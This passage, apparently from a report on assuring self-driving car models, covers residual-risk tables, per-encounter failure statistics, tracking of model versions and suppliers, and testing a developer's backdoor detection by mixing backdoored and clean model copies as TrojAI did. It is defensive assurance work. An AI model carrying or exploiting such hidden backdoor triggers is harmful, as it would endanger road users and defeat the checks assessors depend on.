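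| Run-time check | A separate lidar program, with no trained parts, stops the car for solid objects in its path | Signals, empty closed lanes and needless braking |
| Fleet response | Staff can withdraw the fleet from a location within ten minutes of two matching failures | The harm from those two failures |

A company will be most tempted to leave out the right-hand column, but that column is the most useful one for an assessor because it shows where to look next. In this example, the assessor might ask why the company uses a pretrained model from outside, or whether it could replace that model.

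Because an attacker can stage a rare scene, the developer should state failure rates per encounter with the scene, not per mile. If the car drove safely in all 3,000 independent test runs, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 0.1% of encounters with scenes like those tested. That claim holds for both accidental and staged scenes, if the staged ones resemble those tested.

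The company should list the software version, datasets and suppliers that each claim covers. If it retrains the model, hires a new annotation firm or downloads a new pretrained model, it needs to recheck the affected claims.

Besides reviewing the paperwork, an assessor can test the developer's process for finding backdoors by mixing backdoored and clean copies of the model, as TrojAI did, and counting how many of the backdoored ones the developer finds. The result wouldn't cover triggers the assessor hadn't thought of, but it would provide a measured detection rate instead of a general assurance.
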